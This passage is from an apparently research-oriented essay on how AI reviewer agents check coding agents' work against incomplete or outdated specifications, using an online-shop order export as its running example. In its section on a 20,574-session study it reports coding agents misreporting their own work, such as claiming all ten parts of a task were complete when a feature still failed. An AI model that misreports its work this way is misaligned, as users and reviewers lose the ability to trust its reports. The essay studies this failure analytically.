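Training can supply some missing facts. In one of Zietsman's tests, the planted bug swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Claude called the swapped values correct in all five runs, while Gemini caught the error in all five. A better-trained model could learn this rule because the rule is public. But as Zietsman notes, training data cannot cover an unpublished internal policy, and the shop owner's two-year limit is even less accessible.

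### The result as evidence of intent

The result may be evidence of what the user meant as well as something to judge, but the strictest version of the argument leaves this out. If the user explained to the author agent what "date" meant, the agent's choice reflects that conversation. An informed author agent would deliver different programs to the accountant and the warehouse manager, even if both wrote the same sentence.

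Let q be the probability that the author agent knew the user's intent, and suppose that an uninformed author always chooses the order date. The 70% of users who mean the order date always get it. The 30% who mean the shipping date get the order date only from an uninformed author, which happens with probability 1 − q. If the program uses the order date, the probability that this is right is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3(1 − q)) = 0.7 / (1 − 0.3q)

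This is the original 0.7 when q = 0 and rises to 0.92 when q = 0.8. A program that uses the shipping date would be certain to be right, because only an informed author would have chosen that date.

That certainty depends on uninformed authors never choosing the shipping date. Suppose instead that they choose it one time in ten and that q is only 0.2. A user who wants the shipping date then gets it with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and a user who wants the order date gets the shipping date by mistake with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If the program uses the shipping date, the probability that this is right is

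(0.3 × 0.28) / (0.3 × 0.28 + 0.7 × 0.08) = 0.60

Similarly, an agent is unlikely to contradict the word "all" by adding a filter on cancelled orders for no reason, so a thoughtful reviewer might infer that the user asked for it. But the agent could also have misunderstood, and the code would look the same in either case.

With both sets of numbers, the reviewer's best verdict is to approve whichever date the program uses, so its review of that point adds nothing to the author agent's choice. The inference also requires a value for q, which measures how far the reviewer trusts the author agent to have learned what the user wanted. Independent review is supposed to avoid relying on that trust, and the reviewer can't see the conversation that could justify it.

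### Judging, noticing and knowing

Reviewing a point can require *judging* whether the result meets a requirement that the specification settles, *noticing* that the specification leaves the point undetermined, and *knowing* the answer, for example that this user means the order date. A reviewer cannot know the answer when it is absent from their inputs, but they can still judge settled requirements and notice some of the undetermined points.

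Research on incomplete puzzles defines "undetermined" precisely. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) calls a problem underspecified if the available information does not determine the requested value. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, nobody can calculate how many are left. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats an answer as known only if every possibility consistent with the information gives the same answer.

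A reviewer can apply the same test to a specification. It approves a point if the result is right under every reasonable reading, rejects it if the result is right under none, and calls it undetermined if the readings disagree. Deciding which readings are reasonable is difficult. When Liu and colleagues allowed any missing code that compiled, however unreasonable, GPT-5.4 could produce 19 of the 27 falsely claimed bugs instead of 11. Similarly, a reviewer will call too many points undetermined if it admits every far-fetched reading, but if it considers only the reading it prefers, it will be guessing without noticing.

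A model that judges well may still fail to notice missing information. Li and colleagues gave models problems with one missing fact and asked them to pick the question that would supply it. The models scored above 80% on school mathematics but only 40–50% on logic and planning, and they often failed on problems whose complete versions they could solve. In the planning problems, they tended not to choose "not sure" when it was an option. The study tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

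Huang and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on problems that could lack several facts. The models recognised that something was missing but often underestimated how much and stopped asking too early. In logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. They solved the logic problems correctly once they had the missing values, so weak reasoning does not explain the failures.

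A model can also score well without noticing that information is missing. Huang and colleagues report that a 30-billion-parameter model correctly answered roughly 60–70% of cases on an existing medical benchmark using only the initial, incomplete information. In the invented example, a reviewer that always assumes "date" means the order date would do about as well.

These puzzles are easier than real specifications in one respect, because most of them include explicit rules that connect the known and unknown values, so a model can work out what is missing. The order-export request has no such rules. A reviewer that knows about online shops can see that "date" has two meanings, because the word appears in the request. The request doesn't mention the two-year limit, so a reviewer could raise it only by routinely asking about time limits and every other restriction a user might have in mind.

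## Kinds of gap in a specification

Gaps like the two meanings of "date" and the unstated two-year limit differ in how easy they are to notice, how they arise, and which mistake they make more likely.

### Five kinds of gap in the order export

An *ambiguity* is a word or phrase, such as "date", with more than one reasonable reading, where the readings call for different results. The reviewer sees the word and could notice both readings. If it notices only one, it can err in either direction, as with the accountant and the warehouse manager.

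*Missing information* is something that the user requires but the specification omits. The time zone and the two-year limit are both missing, but the time zone is easier to notice. A program needs a time zone to turn a timestamp into a day, so a reviewer that reads the code will find a choice that the request doesn't cover. A program can export every order without choosing a period, so nothing in its code shows that a limit is missing. Missing information mostly leads to false acceptance, because a reviewer that has only the specification can't check for a requirement that was never written down.

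A *conflict* is a pair of statements that no single result can satisfy. The one-sentence request doesn't contain one, but suppose the user had added that the file must leave out cancelled orders and that its row count must match the order count on the customer's account page. The conflict becomes visible only when someone opens the page and finds that it counts cancelled orders. For the test customer, the first requirement then calls for ten rows and the second for twelve. A reviewer that enforces one requirement without noticing the conflict may reject a file that the user would have accepted, and a fresh reviewer may enforce the other on the next attempt.

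*Outdated text* no longer matches what the user wants. "All of a customer's orders" became outdated when the user agreed to leave out cancelled ones. The reviewer sees a clear sentence and a program that violates it, and wrongly rejects the program.

*Latitude* is a choice that the user deliberately leaves to the author agent, such as the file name. Unless the user specifies that any name will do, latitude looks the same as missing information, because the request omits the file name just as it omits the time zone. The likely error is a false rejection, in which the reviewer demands a particular name that the user didn't require.

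The accepted set U (the programs the user would accept) and the admitted set ⟦s⟧ (the programs that satisfy the specification) make the differences more exact:

| Kind | Example | How the sets relate | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "date" | Each reading has its own ⟦s⟧ | Either |
| Missing information | The two-year limit | ⟦s⟧ contains programs outside U | False acceptance |
| Conflict | Ten rows and twelve rows | ⟦s⟧ is empty | False rejection |
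| Outdated text | "all", after the agreement on cancelled orders | ⟦s⟧ leaves out programs in U | False rejection |
| Latitude | The file name | Both sets allow any reasonable option | False rejection |

One word can contain more than one kind of gap. "All" is outdated for cancelled orders and doesn't limit the period, so a user could easily correct the first problem and leave the second.

### Harmful and harmless ambiguity

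Most sentences have several possible readings if the reader tries hard enough, and a reviewer that reported all of them would be useless. In requirements engineering, *Identifying Nocuous Ambiguities in Natural Language Requirements* (Chantree, Nuseibeh and colleagues, 2006) calls an ambiguity *nocuous*, or harmful, if it is likely to cause misunderstandings because different readers interpret it differently. An ambiguity is innocuous if readers all interpret it the same way, so whether it is harmful depends on the readers as well as the wording.

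In the order export, "amount" could mean the number of items, but almost everyone would take it to mean money. "Date" is harmful because the shop records two dates for each order, and the accountant and the warehouse manager read the word differently, even though it isn't especially ambiguous in ordinary English.

Harmful ambiguities can go unnoticed for a long time. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) pointed out in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* that customers and developers can disagree about what a requirement means without knowing it. If each finds the sentence clear, neither has a reason to ask.

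An ambiguity can also be harmless because the choice of reading makes no difference to the result. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, count a requirement as ambiguous for code generation only if two plausible interpretations, I and I′, produce different outputs for at least one input x:

F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x)

F_I(x) is the output that interpretation I requires. If the shop sold only downloads and delivered them immediately, both readings of "date" would give the same file.

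*Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, a teaching exercise from the University of Texas, suggests that giving a specification to several models and checking whether they agree can be a misleading test for harmful ambiguity. Six agents each wrote a rate limiter, a program that decides whether a client may make another request. Two used Anthropic's Haiku model, two used Sonnet, one used Opus and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

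The written contract described a *token bucket*, in which each client has a balance of tokens that refills over time up to a fixed capacity. A request that the client can afford spends tokens, and any other request is denied without spending any. The contract did not say whether a request could cost zero or fewer tokens, or what to do with one that costs more than the bucket can ever hold. All six programs then processed the same sequence of 22 events:

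| Case left open | What the six programs did | Behaviour required by the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 0 | All six allowed the request | Reject it |
| Cost of −1 | Five allowed it, and in four programs the balance rose above capacity | Reject it |
| Cost of 10 with a capacity of 5 | Five returned a time at which to try again | Deny it and never retry |

The agents agreed on the wrong behaviour for most of these points. A program that relied on the third answer would schedule a retry that could never succeed. This was one small contract, and no reader could have worked out the required behaviour from it. Still, the result resembles the file-copying task in which six models all chose the same wrong direction. Models share habits, so when an author agent and a reviewer interpret a sentence the same way, that is weak evidence that the user does too.

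### How much implementations diverge

Larger experiments do find that programs diverge when requirements are unclear, though by less than one might expect. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called Orchid from 1,304 short programming tasks. Models rewrote each task in four ways, one for each type of ambiguity:

- **Lexical.** A word has several meanings. For example, a "pattern" can be a literal piece of text or a regular expression, which is a formula for matching text.
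- **Syntactic.** The grammar allows several readings. In "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it", the word "it" can refer to the sorted list or to the original one.
- **Semantic.** A whole phrase has several meanings, even if its individual words are clear.
- **Vagueness.** The requirement omits a necessary detail. In the terms used here, this is missing information rather than ambiguity.

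People checked 1,312 of the 5,216 rewritten requirements, which took more than 246 hours. Six models then wrote five programs for each original and each rewritten requirement, and the researchers ran the original tests on all of them.

The share of programs that passed fell by 7.2 percentage points on average, and GPT-4 accounts for a good part of that drop. On the tasks from BigCodeBench, one of the two source benchmarks, GPT-4 lost 27 to 32 points under every type of ambiguity, while no other model lost more than about 10. A drop that large and uniform may have some cause other than ambiguity.

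The *conflict rate*, the share of pairs of programs that differ on at least one test result, measures divergence more directly. On the tasks from HumanEval+, the other source, the rate between programs from GPT-4 rose from 14.1% to 28.3%, and the rate between programs from DeepSeek-V3 rose from 6.8% to 17.5%. Between programs from different models, it rose only from 30.6% to 36.5%. Those programs already disagreed often when the requirements were clear, presumably because some of them had bugs. A difference between two implementations therefore doesn't by itself show that the specification has a gap.

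Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, varied how much people had to write down before using a model. Each of the 72 participants used ChatGPT-4o for one of two loosely described Python tasks, such as suggesting meeting times within "typical working hours". One group could start immediately. The second group first filled in a template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The third group's template also covered edge cases, tie-breaking rules, forbidden behaviour and *invariants*, which are conditions that must always hold.

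Out of 33 hidden tests, the first group's programs failed 21.5 on average. A general outline reduced this to 19.7 in the second group, and questions about particular kinds of gap reduced it to 11.4 in the third. The failure rate fell most in tests of invariants, from 93% to 31%. Failures from unsupported assumptions fell from 58% to 24%.

The statistical support is mixed. A simple comparison found highly significant differences among the three groups, but in an adjusted model the difference between the first and third groups was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205).

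The hidden tests are also not fully authoritative, because Onagh and Nayebi based them on the task descriptions and on plausible rules for each domain. The participants had nobody to ask about those rules, so another user might have accepted some of the programs that failed. Even the third group, whose members had filled the gaps in writing but with their own guesses, failed about a third of the tests.

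Writing out the details made people more cautious. Participants without a template overestimated their programs' pass rate by about 23 percentage points, while the third group underestimated theirs by 22.

### Removing information from tasks that work

It is hard to tell from these experiments how much damage any one omission did. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data and evaluation company Scale AI, isolated the damage by removing pieces of the instructions from tasks that agents could already do at least in part. The tasks came from three benchmarks: TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company; SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real software repairs; and MCP-Atlas, which tests how well agents choose and use tools.

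A model first divided each task's instructions into small segments and sorted them into four types:

- **Goals** describe what to produce and what counts as finished.
- **Constraints** are rules and limits, such as a time range or a rule about which items to include. The two-year limit and the exclusion of cancelled orders would both belong here.
- **Inputs** identify the files, databases or other sources to use.
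- **Context** is background knowledge, such as company jargon or business rules.

The model also estimated how badly the task would fail without each segment (criticality) and how easily an agent could guess the missing content (guessability), each as 0, 0.5 or 1. These gave a priority score:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

A segment scores 1 if it is essential and impossible to guess, and 0 if an agent could certainly guess it. The model then deleted one or two segments from each task and edited the remaining text to read smoothly.

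Pu and colleagues judged how harmful each deletion was by running agents on the shortened task several times and recording which of the original task's checks had passed at the end of each run, rather than by relying on the model's estimates. A variant is *outcome-critical* if every run fails, *divergent* if at least one run succeeds but the runs end differently, and *benign* if every run reaches the same successful end. The published set contains 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. The researchers chose that mix, so it doesn't show how common each class is in real requests.

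The table below gives the percentage of MCP-Atlas tasks that each model completed at least once in three attempts. In the "may ask" columns, the agent could ask a simulated user questions. The simulated user was a model that knew the original instructions and answered only questions about the removed segments.

| Model | Complete instructions | One segment removed | One removed, may ask | Two segments removed | Two removed, may ask |
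|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

The fall is this large partly because the researchers chose half of these variants from tasks on which every earlier run had failed. The recovery is more informative. On the outcome-critical variants, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 14% of the time without questions and 70% with them, so it could usually complete the task once it had the missing fact. These rates don't measure whether a question is worth interrupting the user for.

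When they could ask the user questions, four of the five models did better with two segments missing than with one. Pu and colleagues suggest that the user had more to tell them. Another possible explanation is that a larger gap is easier to notice. The comparison is rough because the one-segment and two-segment variants came from different tasks.

The type of missing information mattered too. On MCP-Atlas, without asking questions, the models succeeded on 31–37% of variants that lacked a constraint and 75–92% of those that lacked context. The context group was small, and a variant with two missing segments could count under two types. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone reviewing work against a short request, because people often forget to mention constraints.

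How someone removes information from a task also affects whether an agent notices the gap. On tasks from TheAgentCompany, deleting segments produced 146 outcome-critical variants, while replacing them with vague words produced 173. The researchers observed that vague phrases like "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas a deletion might alert them that something is missing.

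One of the tasks originally asked for spreadsheet headers in a particular sky blue and for all values to be horizontally centred in their cells. Deleting the centring requirement left an instruction to make sure that all cell values are in their cells, which is odd enough to make a reader question it. Another version asked for the headers in "an appropriate color", which seems to let the agent choose, although the original task required one exact shade.

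### Requests that are complete but wrong

Deleting information from a task sometimes left a complete and valid request for something else, which Pu and colleagues call a *new task*. For example, removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves "Find me all users". An agent that receives the shorter version will return every user on every run and fail the original task's checks each time.

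The researchers identify such cases in two steps. First, all runs must fail and end in the same state. Such a variant also fits the definition of outcome-critical, so in the second step a model judges whether the runs gave the same answer and whether that answer completes the shortened request exactly as written. If so, the variant is a new task. Of 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany, 18 were new tasks, and the researchers left them out of the benchmark.

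This makes sense in a test of whether agents ask when they should, since an agent that returns all users has followed the text. But the user still wanted only people aged 18 to 34. These omissions are the most dangerous for a specification-only reviewer, because the result passes every check that can be based on the text. The order export's missing time limit belongs to this class. The user wanted orders from the last two years, but the written task was only "Export all of a customer's orders."

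Running several agents and comparing their results wouldn't reveal the omission, because the runs all agree. Pu and colleagues could recognise new tasks only because they had the longer originals, which a reviewer does not. Their 18 cases are also weak evidence of how often users leave out a limit in this way. The pipeline instructed the model to create shortened requests with several reasonable interpretations. This made new tasks less likely, so they could be a larger share of real omissions.

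People who know the original task can easily see a gap that isn't visible in the text. Yang and colleagues illustrate vagueness with a task that originally asked for the product of a number's odd digits. Their rewritten version asks for "the product of the digits", and they treat "odd digits only" as one plausible interpretation. For 3526, the original gives 15 and the rewritten version gives 180. Hardly anyone who saw only the rewritten version would think to leave out the even digits, so it is closer to a new task than to an ambiguous one.

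Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik (2026) deliberately produced such cases in *VeriLadder*, a dataset of circuit designs written in the hardware language Verilog. They changed a single fact in each of a set of precise specifications, along with the matching code. One specification described a circuit that adds two numbers and returns 255 whenever the sum is larger than 255. The altered version returns 254 instead. A second model, which saw only the altered text, built the circuit five times, and all five matched the altered circuit. The dataset contains 8,397 of these variants, each with a specification that is precise enough to build from but wrong for anyone who wanted the original circuit.

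### What a reviewer can detect from the text

A specification-only reviewer, which can examine ⟦s⟧ but not U, can find gaps that show up in ⟦s⟧ alone. These include ambiguities, where the reviewer can see that a phrase allows several readings, and conflicts, where it can work out that no program satisfies every line. Finding some conflicts, like the one about the account page, also requires access to the project.

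Councilman and colleagues propose listing the choices that a program makes beyond its specification. Such a list would include both the time zone and the file name. But the reviewer cannot tell from the specification that the user cares about the time zone and not the file name, so it cannot distinguish missing information from latitude.

The two-year limit and the agreement on cancelled orders stay out of reach, because on both points the text gives a clear answer, "all".

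A model may not reliably find an ambiguity even when it can be found in principle. When Yang and colleagues asked models whether requirements were ambiguous, only about half of the ones the models flagged were ambiguous. Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of the requirements with lexical ambiguity in the HumanEval+ set, but it flagged almost as many clear ones. For syntactic ambiguity in the BigCodeBench tasks, it reported a problem without locating it in 73% of cases. The newest model in the study dates from January 2025, so current models may well do better.

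Clear but false statements in a specification seem to do more damage than gaps a reviewer can see. Rajabi and colleagues graded 14,292 circuit descriptions on whether they were true of the circuit, unambiguous, complete and possible to check, then had a model try to rebuild each circuit from its description alone. The model succeeded for 76% of the circuits when all four grades were good, 55% when only completeness was poor, 52% when the only problem was ambiguity, and 19% when the only problem was that the description was false or contradicted itself.

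The model that graded those descriptions could recognise false statements because it had a checked account of what each circuit does, and the study treated the circuit as correct by definition. A specification-only reviewer can also compare the result with the text, but when the two differ, it can't tell which is wrong.

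## Decisions made in conversation that never reach the specification

A result that contradicts its specification can still be right, because the user may have settled the point after writing the request. This happened with cancelled orders in the order export. A choice the user made or approved in conversation is a *settled decision*. Users of coding agents make such decisions throughout a session, and no one is required to copy them into the request.

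### How the request falls behind

In the order export, it happens in five steps:

1. The user writes one sentence, which is enough to start the work.
2. The author agent reads the shop's code, finds that an order can have the status "cancelled", and asks whether to include such orders.
3. The user says no.
4. The agent adds a filter to the code.
5. Nobody edits the sentence, and the reviewer receives it with the word "all" still in place.

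The edit to the request is easy to forget because nobody is waiting for it. The agent can work from the user's reply, which is already in its context, and the user gets the file they wanted. Only the reviewer needs the corrected request, and it hasn't started work yet.

The agent could also have skipped the question and exported everything. The user would then have opened the file, seen the cancelled orders and told the agent to remove them. The user makes the same decision in both cases, but here it is a correction, and corrections are far more common than questions from the agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against a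 finished response in 45.7%.

Some of that pushback contains no new decision, because Baumann and colleagues also count reports that something failed, such as a crash. The developers studied were early adopters, so the rates may differ for others.

In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 74,998 messages that developers sent in 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two assistants that work inside a code editor. A model labelled each message by what the developer was doing, and a message could have more than one label. Developers asked for something new in only 5.9% of messages. In 24.8% they adjusted code that already existed or was in progress, and in 7.2% they redirected the assistant when its code ran but did not do what they intended.

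Some of these messages corrected a misunderstanding. Others came after the developer had changed their mind or another part of the system had changed. Many were very short, such as "sans tiret" (French for "without a hyphen") and "Nope, still gray." A reviewer who read these in a specification would not know which hyphen the developer meant or what was supposed to stop being gray, so somebody has to turn such messages into full statements before adding them.

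About 7% of the messages asked for documentation, including plans and lists of requirements, and some developers later asked the assistant to check the code against those files. The figure covers every kind of document, so it doesn't show how many decisions were written down. Tang and colleagues also found that developers start new chats to clear the assistant's context while continuing the same task, which may leave a decision in an old conversation that even the author agent can no longer see.

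### Which decisions bind a reviewer

A conversation contains many statements that look like decisions, and they don't all have the same authority. It helps to sort them by what the user did:

| What happened | Example from the order export | Does it bind the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|
| The user stated the decision | The user writes that cancelled orders should stay out | Yes |
| The agent proposed it and the user approved | The agent suggests leaving them out and the user agrees | Yes |
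| The agent proposed it and the user did not object | The agent mentions that it will use UTC, and the user replies about something else | Not clearly |
| The agent reports that the user agreed | A comment in the code says that the user wanted UTC | No, it is a claim to check |

Only the decisions in the first two rows are settled. They should take precedence over the written request where they conflict with it, because the same person made them more recently. Any later decision would take precedence over them.

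Approval covers only what the user understood they were approving. In the editor study, 5.5% of messages told the assistant to carry on without adding any requirement, often with a single word such as "continue". If the agent had just proposed to leave out cancelled orders and nothing else, "continue" clearly approves that proposal. If the proposal was the eighth item in a long plan, the user may never have read it, and the case is closer to the third row. Some developers wrote "you decide", which lets the agent choose but doesn't approve any particular option.

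A user who doesn't object hasn't necessarily accepted the work. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in users' commits (saved versions of the project), and most of the rest was code that users chose not to commit. Users can discard work without saying why. A shop owner who ignores the remark about UTC may have accepted it, overlooked it or decided to fix it by hand later.

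An agreement also carries less authority when the author agent reports it secondhand. Suppose the user asked for cancelled orders to be left out, and the agent tells the reviewer this in a note. An agent that had misunderstood the conversation could write the same note, so the reviewer has to treat the agreement as an unverified claim unless the record includes the user's own words and somebody can check them.

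### Misread intent in 20,574 sessions

The largest of these studies, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examines misunderstandings between agents and developers in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Most of the sessions came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories in a project's repository, and 5,785 came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. The researchers counted a misunderstanding only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back.

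GPT-5.4 did most of the reading, in three passes:

- **Extraction.** The model read each session as a whole, because a complaint in turn 8 may make sense only beside an instruction in turn 3. It wrote a record of each breakdown with a description, a confidence score and quotations with their turn numbers. The researchers dropped records with low confidence.
- **Validation.** The model then judged whether the quotations in each record supported its claim. This pass kept 16,118 of 29,896 records, or 53.9%.
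- **Labelling.** The model labelled the remaining episodes by symptom, cause, damage and resolution. An episode could have several symptoms.

Two experts checked 200 of the validated records and judged 93% to be real breakdowns. Annotators read 30 sessions to look for missed episodes and rated coverage 1.77 out of 2 on average.

The agent had misread the developer's intent in 26.95% of the episodes, and 44.10% of those involved an underspecified instruction. That comes to roughly 1,900 episodes, or 12% of the total. In one, a developer asked whether they could "paginate" a page of memes. The agent built a page that loads more memes as the user scrolls, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page.

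The 44.10% figure is reported more precisely than the labelling supports. Two researchers who independently labelled 100 episodes chose the same causes for only 65% of them. The model matched their final cause labels 72% of the time, and its accuracy for symptoms was 84%.

The most common symptom, in 38.33% of episodes, was that the agent violated a constraint the developer had stated explicitly. If the developer stated it only in the chat, a specification-only reviewer cannot catch the violation. If the author agent had forgotten the agreement and exported the cancelled orders too, the reviewer would have approved the file. A decision missing from the specification can therefore cause a false acceptance as well as a false rejection.

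Another 22.58% of the episodes involved agents that misreported their own work. One developer asked for a full check of a task, and the agent answered that all ten parts were complete. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because a database column didn't exist. These episodes are only indirect evidence on the last row of the table because the agents misreported work rather than agreements. They still give a reviewer good reason not to take an agent's word that the user agreed.

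In 90.67% of the episodes, Tang and colleagues could not tell, even from the full transcript, whether anyone had resolved the problem. A reviewer who read the chat would learn that the developer objected to something, but might not learn what they finally accepted.

The study counts visible pushback, so it can both miss and overcount decisions that never reach the specification. The agreement about cancelled orders would not appear in its data, because the agent asked a sensible question and the user answered it. A developer who corrects an agent may also update the written request, and the study would count a breakdown even though the reviewer has everything it needs.

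None of these studies directly measures how often settled decisions are missing from specifications or from pull requests (proposed code changes, usually with a written description). A researcher would have to list the decisions in each conversation and look for each one in the text the reviewer received. SWE-chat would be a good place to start because it links sessions to the code developers committed.

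### Blaming the agent for what the log left out

The validation pass in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* also shows how a language model judges an agent's work when it has only part of the evidence. The first pass had instructions to ground every claim in the conversation and to leave out doubtful cases. Nearly half of its records still failed validation, for these reasons:

| Problem with the record | Share of rejected records |
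|---|---|
| The agent may have done the work outside the log | 35.68% |
| It claimed a misread intention, but the developer had corrected nothing | 19.60% |
| It objected to an unrequested action that the developer had not complained about | 14.97% |
| The session ended before the agent could finish | 12.96% |
| It relied on facts about the project that the log did not show | 8.70% |
| Other reasons | 8.09% |

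Tang and colleagues sort these problems into two groups. In 42.28% of the rejected records, the model mostly applied its own standard for how an agent should behave, though the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. In the other 57.72%, it blamed the agent for something that information outside the log could have explained.

The extracting model had the conversation but not the whole project, and a specification-only reviewer is in roughly the opposite position. The reviewer could easily make the same two mistakes, by objecting to a choice the user was happy with or by treating an agreement it can't see as an error. The percentages don't apply to the reviewer, since finding complaints in a chat log is a different task from checking code against a request.

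The researchers also tested the validation instructions without their descriptions of eight specific ways a record could be invalid. The share of records that passed rose from 56.2% to 74.0%, and of the 30 records they checked among those that now passed, 27 were false. A general demand for evidence was evidently much less effective at catching false records than a list of known mistakes.

A similar second pass might remove some of a reviewer's unfounded complaints, but it would probably keep the one about cancelled orders. The validator in the study could discard claims that the quotations didn't support, but an out-of-date quotation from the request does support this complaint.

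### Requirements that arrive later

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, tested what happens to code when requests arrive in stages. Their benchmark, FeatureLoop, contains 61 programming tasks from 34 repositories. In one, the agent first adds a menu to a drawing program that creates connected shapes. A later request is to reroute the connecting lines when somebody drags a shape. After each stage, tests check the new behaviour and everything requested before it.

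Of the 147 groups of later requirements in the tasks, 85 depended on information the user had not yet given or on something discovered during the work, so even a very careful reader could not have inferred them from the earlier requests. The average number of active test groups rose from 1.15 at the first stage to 4.11 at the last. A reviewer with only the opening request would therefore have a basis for checking little more than a quarter of the groups active at the last stage.

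Let Q_i be the set of requirements in force at stage i, and A_{i+1} the requirements that the next request adds. In FeatureLoop, requirements only accumulate:

Q_{i+1} = Q_i ∪ A_{i+1}

Any result that meets the final requirements also meets the first ones. A reviewer that knows only Q_1 and applies it correctly will therefore accept some unfinished work but never reject good work, unless it objects to the additions themselves. *spec-reviewer* might do so because it has a label for extra implementations.

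Real users also withdraw requirements. If D_{i+1} is the set that the user drops, the rule becomes:

Q_{i+1} = (Q_i \ D_{i+1}) ∪ A_{i+1}

In the order export, D contains the requirement to include cancelled orders. A reviewer that still enforces this requirement will reject a correct result. FeatureLoop has no withdrawn requirements, so it can't measure how well agents cope when a user reverses an earlier decision.

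It does show that new requests often damage earlier work. Across the 12 models that Feng and colleagues tested, 11.4% of previously passing requirements failed a later check. When a stage failed and the agent received failure reports, it got everything working within two corrections only 15.4% of the time. A specification-only reviewer will therefore find a change in earlier behaviour hard to interpret. If a feature from the first request no longer works, the agent may have broken it or the user may have asked for its removal, and the original text is the same in both cases.

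Writing down every requirement before the work begins would help the reviewer, but the agents in this benchmark did worse when they received all the requirements at once. They completed 40.3% of the tasks that way, 51.6% when the requirements came in stages, and 64.1% when they also received reports of failures. The staged versions gave the agents more attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order. The results still give users a practical reason to work in stages, and much of the information in the later requests did not exist at the start.

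### The same problem in human teams

Software companies had this problem long before they had AI agents. *Challenges and Practices in Aligning Requirements with Verification and Validation* (Bjarnason, Runeson and colleagues, 2013) reports on interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies. Its introduction describes a case very like the order export, in which people agree to change a requirement but neither involve the testers nor update the specification. The testers then either don't check the changed function or check it incorrectly. The case illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it happens.

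They also cite earlier research on independent testing teams, which often did not know whether a change in the software's behaviour was intended and had no established way to ask. A specification-only reviewer is in much the same position. Recording more links between documents only partly solves this problem. They describe another study in which four of six companies linked their requirements to test cases but admitted that they rarely kept the links up to date.

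In an earlier study of why the information goes missing, *Requirements are Slipping Through the Gaps*, Bjarnason, Wnuk and Regnell (2011) interviewed nine people at a company with around 5,000 employees. All nine agreed, at least in part, that gaps in communication were a problem. The researchers identified four causes: the size of the organisation and its products, gaps between people who work on different phases, poor understanding of other people's roles, and an unclear view of the overall goal. The effects included wasted effort, quality problems and products that did not meet customers' expectations.

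The gaps between phases are the closest parallel to agent review. A specification-only reviewer joins after the user and the author agent have made all their decisions, and both may have moved on by the time it has a question. The interviews are only suggestive evidence, because the researchers started with a list of likely causes, based partly on one author's experience at the company, and asked about any the interviewees did not mention.

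Teams that include agents can lose decisions even when they try hard to record them. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a small scientific team that used agents to analyse biological data. The team kept its specifications in a shared repository. Before an analysis, an agent asked structured questions one at a time, and the team often gathered around the session to agree on the answers. Three people gave three different answers to one question, a disagreement that might otherwise have stayed hidden. But some side decisions that people made while discussing the prompt never entered the prompt, the specification or the agent's context.

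Lindley and colleagues also studied their own shared workspace, where goals and specifications often stayed the same while the team's reasoning changed. The workspace contained transcripts of 186 meetings, so many of the decisions missing from those documents were probably in the files. However, the agents consulted the goals and specifications first, and the volume of material made it hard to establish what everyone was currently working from. A reviewer can therefore end up with an outdated request even if the team stores every conversation.

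Teams also make it harder to rank decisions by authority. A single shop owner who approves a choice also has to live with it. In a team, a biologist might approve a statistical method that only the statistician is qualified to judge, or two members might disagree about a plan that a third has already given to an agent. Lindley and colleagues therefore argue that people and agents need to know who has the authority to make or confirm a decision, whether the decision is still current, and how far the rest of the team accepts it.

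Their third case was a machine-learning research team with seven participants. The team's slides recorded what it had decided, but rarely the alternatives it had rejected or the reasons for its choice, which survived mainly in the memories of people who had attended the meetings. All three cases are small, and the researchers present them as illustrations. But losing the reason for a decision can matter as much as losing the decision itself. The Mars Polar Lander's rule against using early sensor readings was written without its reason, so readers couldn't tell how dangerous it would be to omit the rule.

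## Rejecting work for what was never written, and approving it in silence

When a specification leaves something out, a reviewer can invent a requirement, such as a particular file name for the order export, and reject the work for not meeting it. It can also assume that "date" means the order date and approve the export without mentioning the assumption. Giving a verdict based on an unstated assumption about a gap is *silent completion*. It can cause false rejections too, for instance if the reviewer assumes that "date" means the shipping date. In either case, the user can't tell from the verdict that the reviewer filled a gap.

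### Why a stricter reviewer isn't necessarily a better one

Teams often respond to one kind of error by telling the reviewer to be stricter or more lenient. To see whether that helps, it is useful to measure how much more often the reviewer rejects bad work than good work:

separation = P(reject | unacceptable work) − P(reject | acceptable work)

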